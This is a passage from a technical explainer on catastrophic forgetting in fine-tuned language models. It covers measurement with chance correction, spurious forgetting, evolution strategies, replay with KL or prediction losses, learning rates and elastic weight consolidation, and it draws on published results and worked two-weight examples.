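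(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, guessing alone would be expected to turn 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2% of the items from right to wrong. Subtracting this from a raw loss of 10% leaves 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula. The correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Real models often lean toward a wrong answer, so the result is approximate.

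Cho and colleagues did not apply this correction, and two of their held-out tasks have only two options per question. Some of the 3.56% may therefore be questions for which the model never had a firm answer. If a model samples its answers at random, developers can also run the unchanged model twice and count how many answers differ.

### Fifty small losses

Small losses compound over repeated revisions. If each revision keeps 99% of the model's correct answers, and the model never regains a lost one, it will have about 61% of its original correct answers left after 50 revisions (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If each revision keeps 96%, it will have about 13% left.

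For a model to keep 90% of its correct answers through 50 revisions, each revision would have to preserve about 99.8% of them. On a test with 400 correct answers, that allows less than one lost answer per revision. A test of that size can't distinguish a revision that is safe to repeat from one that isn't. Developers who compare each version only with the one before it may therefore approve 50 revisions and end up with a much worse model, so they need to compare each new version with the original as well.

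The calculation illustrates a risk, but the actual losses may be smaller. Models do regain answers, and the least stable answers may be lost first, which would reduce later losses.

Testing many versions on the same items can also help locate a fault. *SEAGym* (2026) reran 80 tasks on each saved version of an agent that revised its own harness. The agent solved more tasks at the end than at the start, but in one saved version an edit had broken how the harness builds messages to the model, and many tasks failed together. *SEAGym* does not count this as ordinary forgetting. The remedy is to fix the code, and retraining would not have helped.

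### What the studies of 2023 found, and what changed

Two works from 2023 did much to establish that fine-tuning damages language models. In the first, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models on a series of instruction tasks. Hou and colleagues report that the models got worse at domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Harmon and colleagues put the loss on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, at about 10%. The second, the TRACE benchmark, trains a model on eight tasks in sequence, including specialist questions, code completion and mathematics. Models trained this way lost general ability and became worse at following instructions and behaving safely.

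Later tests found less damage. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the earlier versions their developers had trained them from, on 12 public benchmarks. After correcting for chance, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in cultural and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues had reported. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, found no significant effect of size between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Bigger models therefore don't consistently forget more.

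The older studies tested something different from the newer one, so their results are not simply wrong. Luo and colleagues taught models one narrow task after another, as did TRACE. Most of the models that Harmon and colleagues tested were finished products, trained on large and often varied data, and their developers had presumably chosen versions that tested well. A company that fine-tunes a model only on refund cases is closer to the conditions of the 2023 studies. Even in the newer study, models trained on a large but narrow set of programming problems showed consistently high forgetting.

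Harmon and colleagues read individual answers from these programming models and found that part of the loss came from the format of the answers. Some models gave a number instead of the required option letter, and others put the answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss it. Such models may still have the knowledge being tested, but a benchmark score doesn't show that.

### Lost knowledge and knowledge the model no longer expresses

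Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built an experiment to tell the two apart. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They first trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about the same 100,000, which added no new facts but taught it to use the facts it had. Finally, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people and kept testing it on the old ones.

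Within 150 steps of training on new people, the model's accuracy on questions about the people it had learned about earlier fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model still stored the earlier facts, Zheng and colleagues took saved versions of it, trained each one briefly on questions about half of the earlier people, and tested it on the other half. This extra training could not have taught the model the birthdays of people who were not in it, so any correct answers had to come from facts the model still stored. Accuracy on that other half stayed near 100% during the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the training on new people.

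Zheng and colleagues measured the drop on the first token of each answer and the recovery on the whole answer. The contrast is no smaller when both are scored on whole answers, because the model ended at about 11% without the recovery training. They call the effect "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it has learned to a given task.

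Zheng and colleagues found similar recoveries in existing chat models, but the evidence there is weaker. A version of Llama 2 refused every harmful request in a test set, refused none after training on ten examples that told it to be an absolutely obedient agent, and refused about 99% after training on ten refusals. Ten examples might be enough to teach a general habit of refusing from scratch, whereas no small set of examples could teach thousands of unrelated birthdays. They also repeated the TRACE sequence with a Llama 3 model, and its accuracy on some tasks fell, occasionally to zero, then rebounded during later training. A TRACE score from one point in training may therefore overstate how much knowledge the model has lost.

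Hidden knowledge is of no use to a customer, but it is easier to restore than lost knowledge. Developers can start by reading the answers marked wrong to see whether the scoring program rejected any correct ones. They can then add a few worked examples to the prompt, which helped with the programming models that Harmon and colleagues tested. If neither works, they can train a copy of the model on some old items and test it on others, as Zheng and colleagues did. Failing to recover the knowledge doesn't prove that it is gone, since another prompt or more training might still work.

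In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that old facts can also return without such help. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For example, group A came from one set of cities and group B from another. The model then learned about new people whose answers came only from B's list. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined without recovering again. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both old groups only declined slowly.

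Their explanation builds on the overlap between inputs, which also caused the damage in the two-weight model. Questions about different people's home cities look much alike to the network. Call the strength of what they share α. A training step on any new fact then moves the internal state of every old fact too, and to a first approximation

change in each old state = −α × (average error signal of the new facts).

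All the new answers come from one list, so their error signals point in the same direction and shift the old states together toward that list. The model then assigns people in group A answers from B's list, even though the differences among group A's states, which encode who came from where, have barely changed.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each internal state to a fixed length. If the part of a state that identifies one person has length 1, and training adds a shared shift of length 3 at right angles to it, the total length is √10, about 3.2. Rescaling then leaves the identifying part with less than a third of the fixed length. This helps at first, when the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned to tell them apart, the shared shift obscures that information too, so training reduces the shift and the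 old facts reappear. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the permanent decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

In a repeat of the test on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on real text, old facts recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with random employers and cities. They did not recover when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, possibly because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful. Removing the single strongest pattern from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts in that case too, but reduced accuracy on the new ones. So a model can retain most of its old knowledge even when its accuracy drops permanently.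 These results come from one small model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

### Temporary drops under evolution strategies

Recovery during training is also central to a dispute about evolution strategies, a way to fine-tune a model without calculating gradients. The method makes, say, 30 copies of the model, adds different random changes to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on the new task. It then moves the original weights by an average of the random changes, in which changes from better-scoring copies count positively and those from worse-scoring copies count negatively.

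Abdi and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026) that training with evolutionary strategies steadily eroded a model's earlier skills, though they tracked only one earlier task. They attributed this to the size of the updates, which moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, did.

Schweighofer and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI lab of Cognizant, which develops the method, examined more tasks. They trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on Countdown, a number puzzle. In the run they describe, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of a text, fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds but returned to its original level by the end. They concluded that this was drift rather than irreversible forgetting. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't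 Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) presented the result to a wider audience as "Temporary Drift, Not Permanent Damage".

That heading is too strong, because HellaSwag accuracy still fell by an average of 8.2 points over three runs with 30 copies per round, with a spread of 9.0 points. If the run that recovered is one of the three, the other two must have lost about 12 points on average. The mean loss across six earlier tasks was 5.2 points.

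Their explanation for the drift is more convincing. With few copies, much of each update is random noise, and nothing corrects the noise in directions that don't affect the puzzle. The weights take a random walk, whose expected squared distance from the start is

(step size)² × (number of rounds) × (number of weights)/(number of copies).

Going from 30 copies to 128 should therefore cut the distance roughly in half, and it did. The average loss on earlier tasks shrank to 0.6 points, and with 256 copies the average score on those tasks rose by 0.3 points. A random walk can also improve an ability for a while, as happened with a test of logical reasoning. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, learning the new facts brings the old ones back. A random walk has no such tendency to return, so developers can't count on it to restore a lost ability.

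Even with 256 copies, the weights moved more than ten times as far as under GRPO, but the KL divergence from the original model on earlier tasks was about the same. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* likewise found in held-out tests that large weight changes don't necessarily cause catastrophic forgetting. So measuring how far the weights moved is a poor substitute for testing what the model does. GRPO can also cause forgetting. When Schweighofer and colleagues used it to train a model on logic problems, the model became much worse at school mathematics.

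Anyone who tests only the final version will miss these rises and falls. Customers get a single version, so it doesn't help them if performance would have recovered after 200 more rounds of training. Testing several saved versions lets developers release a better one or train a little longer.

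## Rehearsing old material during new training

In the two-weight model, alternating steps on the new and old tasks led to weights that solved both. Developers do the same for large networks with replay, which mixes old material, or an imitation of it, into the new training data. This is difficult because a language model has more abilities than anyone can list, and the company revising it often doesn't have the model's original training data.

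### Three sources of old material

The simplest source of rehearsal material is a store of old examples. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept 2% of the data from each task while they trained a small Qwen model on 15 text-generation tasks in sequence. Without replay, the model's final average score was 8.2. Mixing the stored examples into later training raised it to 34.6, and training on all the tasks at once gave 48.2. Their method reached 42.1. It replays often at first and then at growing intervals, measured by how far the weights have moved. It also penalises movement away from the old weights, so this comparison doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

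A second network can also generate the old material. In deep generative replay, which Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, a generator learns to imitate the old inputs, and the previous version of the main network labels them. This avoids storing the old data, but the generator must learn each new kind of input without forgetting the earlier ones.

A language model can both learn new tasks and generate examples of old ones, since it already produces text. Developers freeze a copy of the model before the new training and sample rehearsal text from it. LAMOL, a method from 2019, used special tokens to prompt the model for examples of earlier tasks.

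### The combined loss

Whatever the source, training usually minimises a sum:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × replay loss.

λ sets the weight given to the old material. When λ is zero, training is ordinary fine-tuning, and when it is very high, the model hardly learns the new task.

Two losses are common for replay. One is the usual prediction loss, which treats each token of the replayed text as the right answer. The other is the KL divergence D(old‖new) between the frozen model's next-token probabilities and the new model's, computed at every position in the replayed text.

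Suppose that at some point the old model gives "refund" a probability of 0.7, "repair" 0.2 and "replacement" 0.1, and the new model still gives exactly the same. The KL divergence is zero, so it exerts no pull on the weights. The prediction loss does exert one. For each token, it pushes the model's output score in proportion to

target − current probability,

where the target is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for the others. If the text continues with "repair", the pushes are −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, although the model has forgotten nothing. With the KL penalty, the targets are the old model's probabilities.

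If the old model wrote the text, "refund" appears 70% of the time, and the pushes from the prediction loss cancel out on average because 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Both losses therefore train the model toward the same result. The prediction loss is noisier but uses fewer resources, because it doesn't need the old model's probabilities. The pushes don't cancel when someone else wrote the text, so the prediction loss then trains the model toward that writer's habits.

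### Replay that the model generates itself

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) tested how well a model's own samples can replace its original training data. In the smallest test, a model with two million weights learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary training, the model forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples during the new training eliminated the forgetting. This was an easy case, because the problems were short and rigidly formatted, and the generated examples looked exactly like the originals.

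The second test was closer to practice. They trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, with λ at 10 and a low learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting general text. The KL penalty reduced this forgetting the most, whether the replayed text was real or the model's own, and the prediction loss did almost as well. (A LoRA adapter learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.)

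For the third test, Marek and colleagues taught Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, to a Llama chat model with one billion weights. Chat models are trained to answer users' messages and may not be able to write such messages, so it is unclear how to make one generate a fair sample of what it has learned. They prompted the model with only the marker for the start of a text. It produced text like its pre-training data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage on the origins of Cinderella and the start of a Python program. Llama's training data isn't public, so for comparison they also used public training data from another model, OLMo 3.

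With the KL penalty, both kinds of text prevented almost all the forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. With the prediction loss, the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn an unfamiliar body of text, which fits the calculation above.

### Rehearsing answers instead of unprompted text

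Those three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether a chat model still writes useful answers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models with about four billion weights each on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts, in two separate fields. Scores fell by only 0.4 points on average on MMLU, which they measured from the probabilities of the answer options, but by 35 points on four tests that require a written answer. The models had adopted the short style of the training answers. One wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter to a friend about voting, and the models' typical response to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20.

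The researchers then kept λ at 0.25 and varied what the models rehearsed:

| Rehearsed material | Replay loss | Gain on new facts (points) | Average loss on five general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new training answers | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| The model's own unprompted text | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Prediction | 15.7 | 7.5 |
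| The model's own answers to the same instructions | Prediction | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Replaying unprompted text, as Marek and colleagues did, prevented about two-thirds of the forgetting, while replaying the model's own answers prevented more than 90%. A replay loss acts directly only at the points in a text where developers apply it, and unprompted text is not in the format that users use to talk to a chat model. The two types of replay loss gave similar results on the model's own answers, as expected. Replaying someone else's answers to the same instructions more than doubled the forgetting.

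The rehearsed instructions and the general tests both covered instruction following, mathematics and code. The results are therefore weak evidence about abilities missing from the replay, and Shi and colleagues note that they did not test safety behaviour or long texts. They also compared only the sampling method from Marek and colleagues' work, and ran it under their own training settings.

### Models with no room left

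Replay can't protect an old ability if no setting of the weights fits both the old and new data. Earlier estimates suggest a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with six million weights can store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

Marek and colleagues trained models of this size on a mix of English and Spanish. They trained one on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000 per weight, or about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect the English. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model was close to saturation, so each improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and the weight of the penalty, λ, only set the balance between the two. In further runs, heavily trained models with a strong penalty failed to reach the target in Spanish even after 100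 passes through the data, while those with a weak penalty reached it but had severe forgetting.

A lightly trained model also has less to forget, so this comparison favors it. When Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pre-training loss, the larger ones still forgot less, but replay affected forgetting much more than size did.

This matters for commercial products because developers often keep running costs down by training small models on enormous amounts of text. Marek and colleagues give a figure of up to 60,000 tokens per weight, citing Alibaba's Qwen3 models among others. They inferred spare capacity from model size and loss, without measuring what a model had stored, and most of their models had at most 46 million weights. Nobody can yet say how much spare capacity a particular commercial model has. The amount needed depends on the update,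 since a few hundred refund cases contain far less new information than a second language.

### Learning rate

Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned small English models at different learning rates until each reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting but required proportionally more steps, so a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many. Below a certain point, a lower rate brought no further benefit.

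With replay, training at a high learning rate reached the target much sooner and avoided most of the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. This is likely because large steps disturb old abilities, but the old material in each batch corrects the disturbance before it builds up.

Cho and colleagues measured the effect of the learning rate without replay. They ran the Chinese stance test at five rates, each time training a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on 1,024 examples for 64 steps:

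| Learning rate | New-task gain (points) | Average held-out change (points) | Worst held-out change (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

The lowest rate gave the best result on both the new task and the old ones, so developers would not have had to choose between them here. At the highest rate, the model got worse even at the task it was learning. Each figure averages only two runs, and the two in the second row differed widely.

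The numbers don't transfer to other models. In separate runs, a Qwen model with four billion weights learned the same task at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which had ruined the smaller model, and gained almost 28 points. Developers have to test each model and task to find a safe rate.

### Choosing what to rehearse

Developers can't rehearse every ability, so it matters whether replay also protects the ones it leaves out. Cho and colleagues studied this with a "Task Bank", a list of short descriptions of old tasks, with optional examples. A frozen copy of the model writes new questions and answers for the listed tasks, and developers mix these into the new training data. The bank covered exam questions, school mathematics, plausible continuations of a text, and yes-or-no questions about a passage.

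When the four-billion-weight model learned the stance task without replay, its accuracy on the held-out tasks fell by 4.3 points. When it rehearsed one old task, accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. When it rehearsed all four, held-out accuracy rose by 0.9 points with stored examples and by 1.1 with generated ones. The model learned the new task equally well in every case. Because tasks share weights, broad enough rehearsal can evidently protect even tasks that are not rehearsed. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) likewise favors breadth. It compared two sets of replay data of about the same size and attributes the lower forgetting with one of them to its wider range of facts.

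A broader bank improved retention at every model size in a second series, in which models learned to answer medical exam questions. With all four tasks in the bank, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights had retention of 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% on the held-out tasks, which was 3 to 4.4 percentage points higher than with only the better half of the bank. Even the smallest of these heavily trained models had enough capacity for the medical update.

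Cho and colleagues then asked each model to choose two of the four tasks to rehearse:

- The largest model, after it had seen a description and examples of the medical task, made a choice that gave 95.7% retention. Random choice gave 92.9%, and the model's choice without that information gave 93.4%.
- The model with 1.7 billion weights did no better than random choice.
- The smallest model did 0.8 points worse than random choice.

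This is limited evidence that a large enough model can judge which of its abilities an update will put at risk. The four tasks form only six pairs, and the researchers tried only one new task. The same model chose the tasks, wrote the examples and learned from them, so the advantage may not come from better judgement alone.

No trial has yet shown that a model can draw up the list of tasks to rehearse. In one trial, the 1.7-billion-weight model was given part of the bank and proposed further tasks. After training, its accuracy fell on the medical questions and on all four held-out tasks. On arithmetic word problems it dropped from 78% to 20%, partly because the scoring program could no longer find a valid number in many of its answers. There was no matching run with a fixed bank, so the proposals may not have caused the losses.

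Replay is also largely untested over repeated updates. In a single run with two successive updates, the smallest model lost 12.7 points on its worst held-out task with generated replay and 8.8 points without replay. With stored examples, it lost nothing on any of the four tasks.

### Continual pre-training

The question of how much to replay arose on a larger scale when developers wanted to train existing models on hundreds of billions of new tokens instead of starting again. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues gave an influential early answer in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). Developers usually lower the learning rate to a small value by the end of pre-training, and a model that continues at that value learns new text poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised the rate and then lowered it again. This improved learning but increased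 forgetting, which they countered with replay.

In their hardest test, a model with 405 million weights had learned from 300 billion tokens of mostly English text and then trained on 200 billion tokens of German. The replayed English took the place of some of the German, so the total stayed the same:

| Share of replay | Loss on the old English text | Loss on the German text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on German | 2.17 | – |
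| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% prevented about half of the rise in loss on the English text, and replaying 25% prevented almost 90%. With 25% replay, the average of the two losses matched that of a new model trained on all 500 billion tokens. When the new data was also English, the model forgot far less, and 5% replay came close to full retraining.

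Some developers who adopted the recipe replayed a large share of old data. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 30% replay while training one of its models on six trillion more tokens, and that another team used 60% in a shorter final phase.

Replaying a fixed share of old material also means training on texts that the model isn't forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) score a pool of old and new texts at each step and train on the highest-scoring half. An old text's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new text's score is its current loss minus its loss under a copy that has already trained fully on the new data, which measures how much is left to learn. Every old text starts with a score of zero, so training begins with new texts and adds old ones as the model forgets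 them.

On legal texts, models trained with this method learned as much as those trained with a fixed 10% replay share, and their general loss rose 43% less (0.071 instead of 0.125). On German, the replay share came to 24% overall, though no one had set it. The method takes more compute because developers must first train the specialised copy and then score twice as many texts as they use. The advantage on question-answering tests was smaller when Thede and colleagues had to use another model's pre-training data in place of the original.

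### Setting the amount, the source and the learning rate

A developer first has to decide whether to add replay to the new examples or replace some of them with it. Cho and colleagues tested replacement by filling 59 of 256 training slots with generated replay. The drop on the worst held-out task shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5. That loss in medical gain amounts to three or four answers on a test of at most 512 questions, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. Some loss is expected, though, because the model saw fewer medical examples.

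Replay may even help with the new task if developers keep all the new examples. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that small models without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to do equally well. For Llama models with eight billion weights, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on web navigation and 2 points on questions in Basque. The benefit was largest where pre-training had included little of the new material. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first steps of training and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. However, replay lengthens training. If a fraction ρ of the steps goes to replay, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or a third more at 25%.

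No replay share or value of λ suits every case. Marek and colleagues used a λ of 10 in their mathematics test, while Shi and colleagues chose 0.25 after trying four values. With λ at 4, one of Shi's models learned a quarter less than at 0.25 and retained only slightly more. Ibrahim and colleagues noticed that the differences between replay shares appear very early in training, so developers can compare several shares in short trial runs before starting a full one.

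For a chat product such as the refund assistant, the best-supported source is the current model's own answers to a broad set of instructions, in the format that customers use. The company would need to generate this set of about ten thousand answers only once, and Shi and colleagues reused the same set in both fields. The company could add past customer questions to cover abilities that general instructions miss. It must leave out any question whose answer is supposed to change, because training on old answers also reinforces their errors. For example, an old answer that promises 30 days for a laptop would train the model against the new rule.

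A low learning rate is the safer starting point, and for a few hundred refund cases the extra training steps take little compute. A higher rate makes sense for large updates, once replay is in place and tests on held-out tasks show that it works. If, at every learning rate the company tries, raising λ stops the new learning and lowering it brings the forgetting back, the model may be close to saturation. The company would then need to use a larger model or store the new material outside the weights.

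## Restricting which weights may change

With replay, every revision has to include old material. Other methods use the old material once, after the model has learned it, and then limit how the weights can change. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), developed at the AI company DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues took the idea from experiments on mice, as they explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things. If researchers undo this growth, the mouse loses the skill. EWC likewise makes the weights that matter most for an old task harder to change.

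### Turning an old task into a penalty

EWC's derivation treats the weights θ as unknown quantities and asks how probable each setting is, given the data. If A and B stand for the data of the old and new tasks, Bayes' rule gives

ln p(θ | A, B) = ln p(B | θ) + ln p(θ | A) + constant.

The term ln p(B | θ) is the negative of the loss on task B. The posterior p(θ | A) is the probability of each setting of the weights given the data from task A, and it becomes the prior for task B. It contains everything about A that the later training needs, so a network that could store it exactly would lose nothing by learning the tasks in sequence.

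Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Training on A ended at some weights θ*, where the slope of −ln p(θ | A) is zero, so near that point the function's shape depends on its curvature. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, writes out the approximation in full:

−ln p(θ | A) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ*ⱼ) + constant.

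The entry Hᵢⱼ measures how changes to weights i and j together affect the old task. Curvature is expensive to calculate directly, so EWC replaces H with N·F, where N is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information:

Fᵢⱼ = average of [∂ ln p(y | x)/∂θᵢ] · [∂ ln p(y | x)/∂θⱼ].

The average is over the old inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities. Computing it requires only ordinary gradients, and for a well-trained network it is close to the curvature per example.

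Two simplifications remain. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries of F, one value Fᵢ for each weight, and it replaces N with an adjustable strength λ. The loss for the new training is then

total loss = loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights.

EWC's penalty approximates the KL penalty used in replay, without needing the old text. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that Fisher information is also the curvature of the KL divergence. For small changes to the weights, D(old‖new) on the old inputs is about ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ*ⱼ). The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from θ*.

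### Solving the two-weight example

The two-weight model starts at (1, 1), where its output for task A is correct, and the loss on task B is ½(w1 − 3)². We calculate the Fisher information matrix F by treating the model's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so that half the squared error is the negative log probability, apart from a constant. The output for A changes by 1 for each unit of change in either weight, so all four entries of F are 1.

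With λ = 1, EWC keeps the two diagonal entries and minimises

½(w1 − 3)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)².

The first weight stops at 2, halfway between its old value and the one B requires. The second weight stays at 1 because B doesn't use it and the penalty holds it in place. At (2, 1), the model gives 3 for task A instead of 2, and 2 for task B instead of 3.

With the full matrix, the penalty is ½[(w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1)]². It is zero whenever one weight rises by as much as the other falls, so the model can move to (3, −1) and solve both tasks.

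| Penalty | Final weights | Output for A (should be 2) | Output for B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1/3 | (2.5, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Diagonal, λ = 3 | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

Changing λ in the diagonal version only moves error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 2. The diagonal entries show that each weight matters to A, but not that a change in one can cancel a change in the other. A full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so EWC uses only the diagonal.

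The original description of EWC was ambiguous about how to handle more than two tasks. It suggested a separate penalty for each old task, based on distance from the weights the network had just after learning that task. Huszár showed that this counts early tasks twice, because the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A. He derived a single penalty based on distance from the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. This also keeps storage constant as the number of tasks grows.

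### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. Ordinary training on the second task ruined the network's performance on the first. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task much better, but the network could no longer learn the second one properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of such tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

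They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, which the agents played in random order and sometimes returned to. Each game counted for at most 1 point, awarded for playing at human level. With ordinary training, an agent never learned more than one game, and its total stayed below 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned several games, but did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each. Three other features of the agent helped EWC in this test: a module that recognised which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate store of recent experience for each game, which it replayed during training.

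Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the importance values by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise that spared the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative. However, noise limited to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise that spared important weights, which means EWC underestimated the importance of some weights.

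A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reproduced the digit results. On shuffled and rotated digits, EWC significantly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

### Telling new classes from old ones

EWC's success depends heavily on what the network has to do after training. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) taught networks the ten digits in five pairs, starting with 0 and 1, and tested them in three ways. In the easiest test, the network was given the pair a digit came from and had to choose between the two. In the second, it wasn't given the pair, but only had to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. In the hardest, it had to identify the digit.

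| Method | Pair given | First or second of an unknown pair | Name the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

EWC did no better than ordinary training on the hardest test, where a network scores about 20% if it recognises 8 and 9 and mistakes every other digit for one of them.

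This is probably because the network was never trained to tell a 0 from an 8. When it learned 0 and 1, the outputs for 8 and 9 weren't used, so the Fisher information from that task doesn't restrict the weights leading into those outputs. While the network learns 8 and 9, every image is one of these two digits, so the network can lower its loss by raising their scores for all images. Suppose an image of a 0 originally produced a score of 5 for "0" and 1 for "1". Even if EWC preserves both scores, the network answers 8 if the score for "8" has risen to 10. Replay trains the network on old and new digits together, so the loss rises whenever the network confuses them.

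A language model always chooses from the same tokens, so it doesn't gain new outputs in this way. But the refund assistant isn't told which round of training a customer's question belongs to, so its situation is more like the second test. EWC's results in that setting vary. On shuffled digits without a task label, it scored 94.3%, and ordinary training scored 78.5%.

### Confident models and missing protection

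The original EWC paper didn't specify how to calculate the Fisher information, and researchers have used several versions. One common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct answer to each old example instead of averaging over the model's possible answers. In the two-weight model, using the empirical Fisher removes all protection. The model makes no error on task A, so the gradient of its loss and the empirical Fisher are both zero, and training on B ends at (3, 1).

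In a classifier, the protection fades more gradually. If the model gives the correct one of two classes a probability p, the squared gradient for that class's output score is (1 − p)² with the shortcut and p(1 − p) with the proper average. At p = 0.99, these are 0.0001 and 0.0099. Both approach zero as the model becomes more confident, so the best-learned tasks can get the least protection. In their first test, van de Ven and Tolias had to set λ several orders of magnitude higher than usual for EWC to work, which they attributed to the tasks being so easy.

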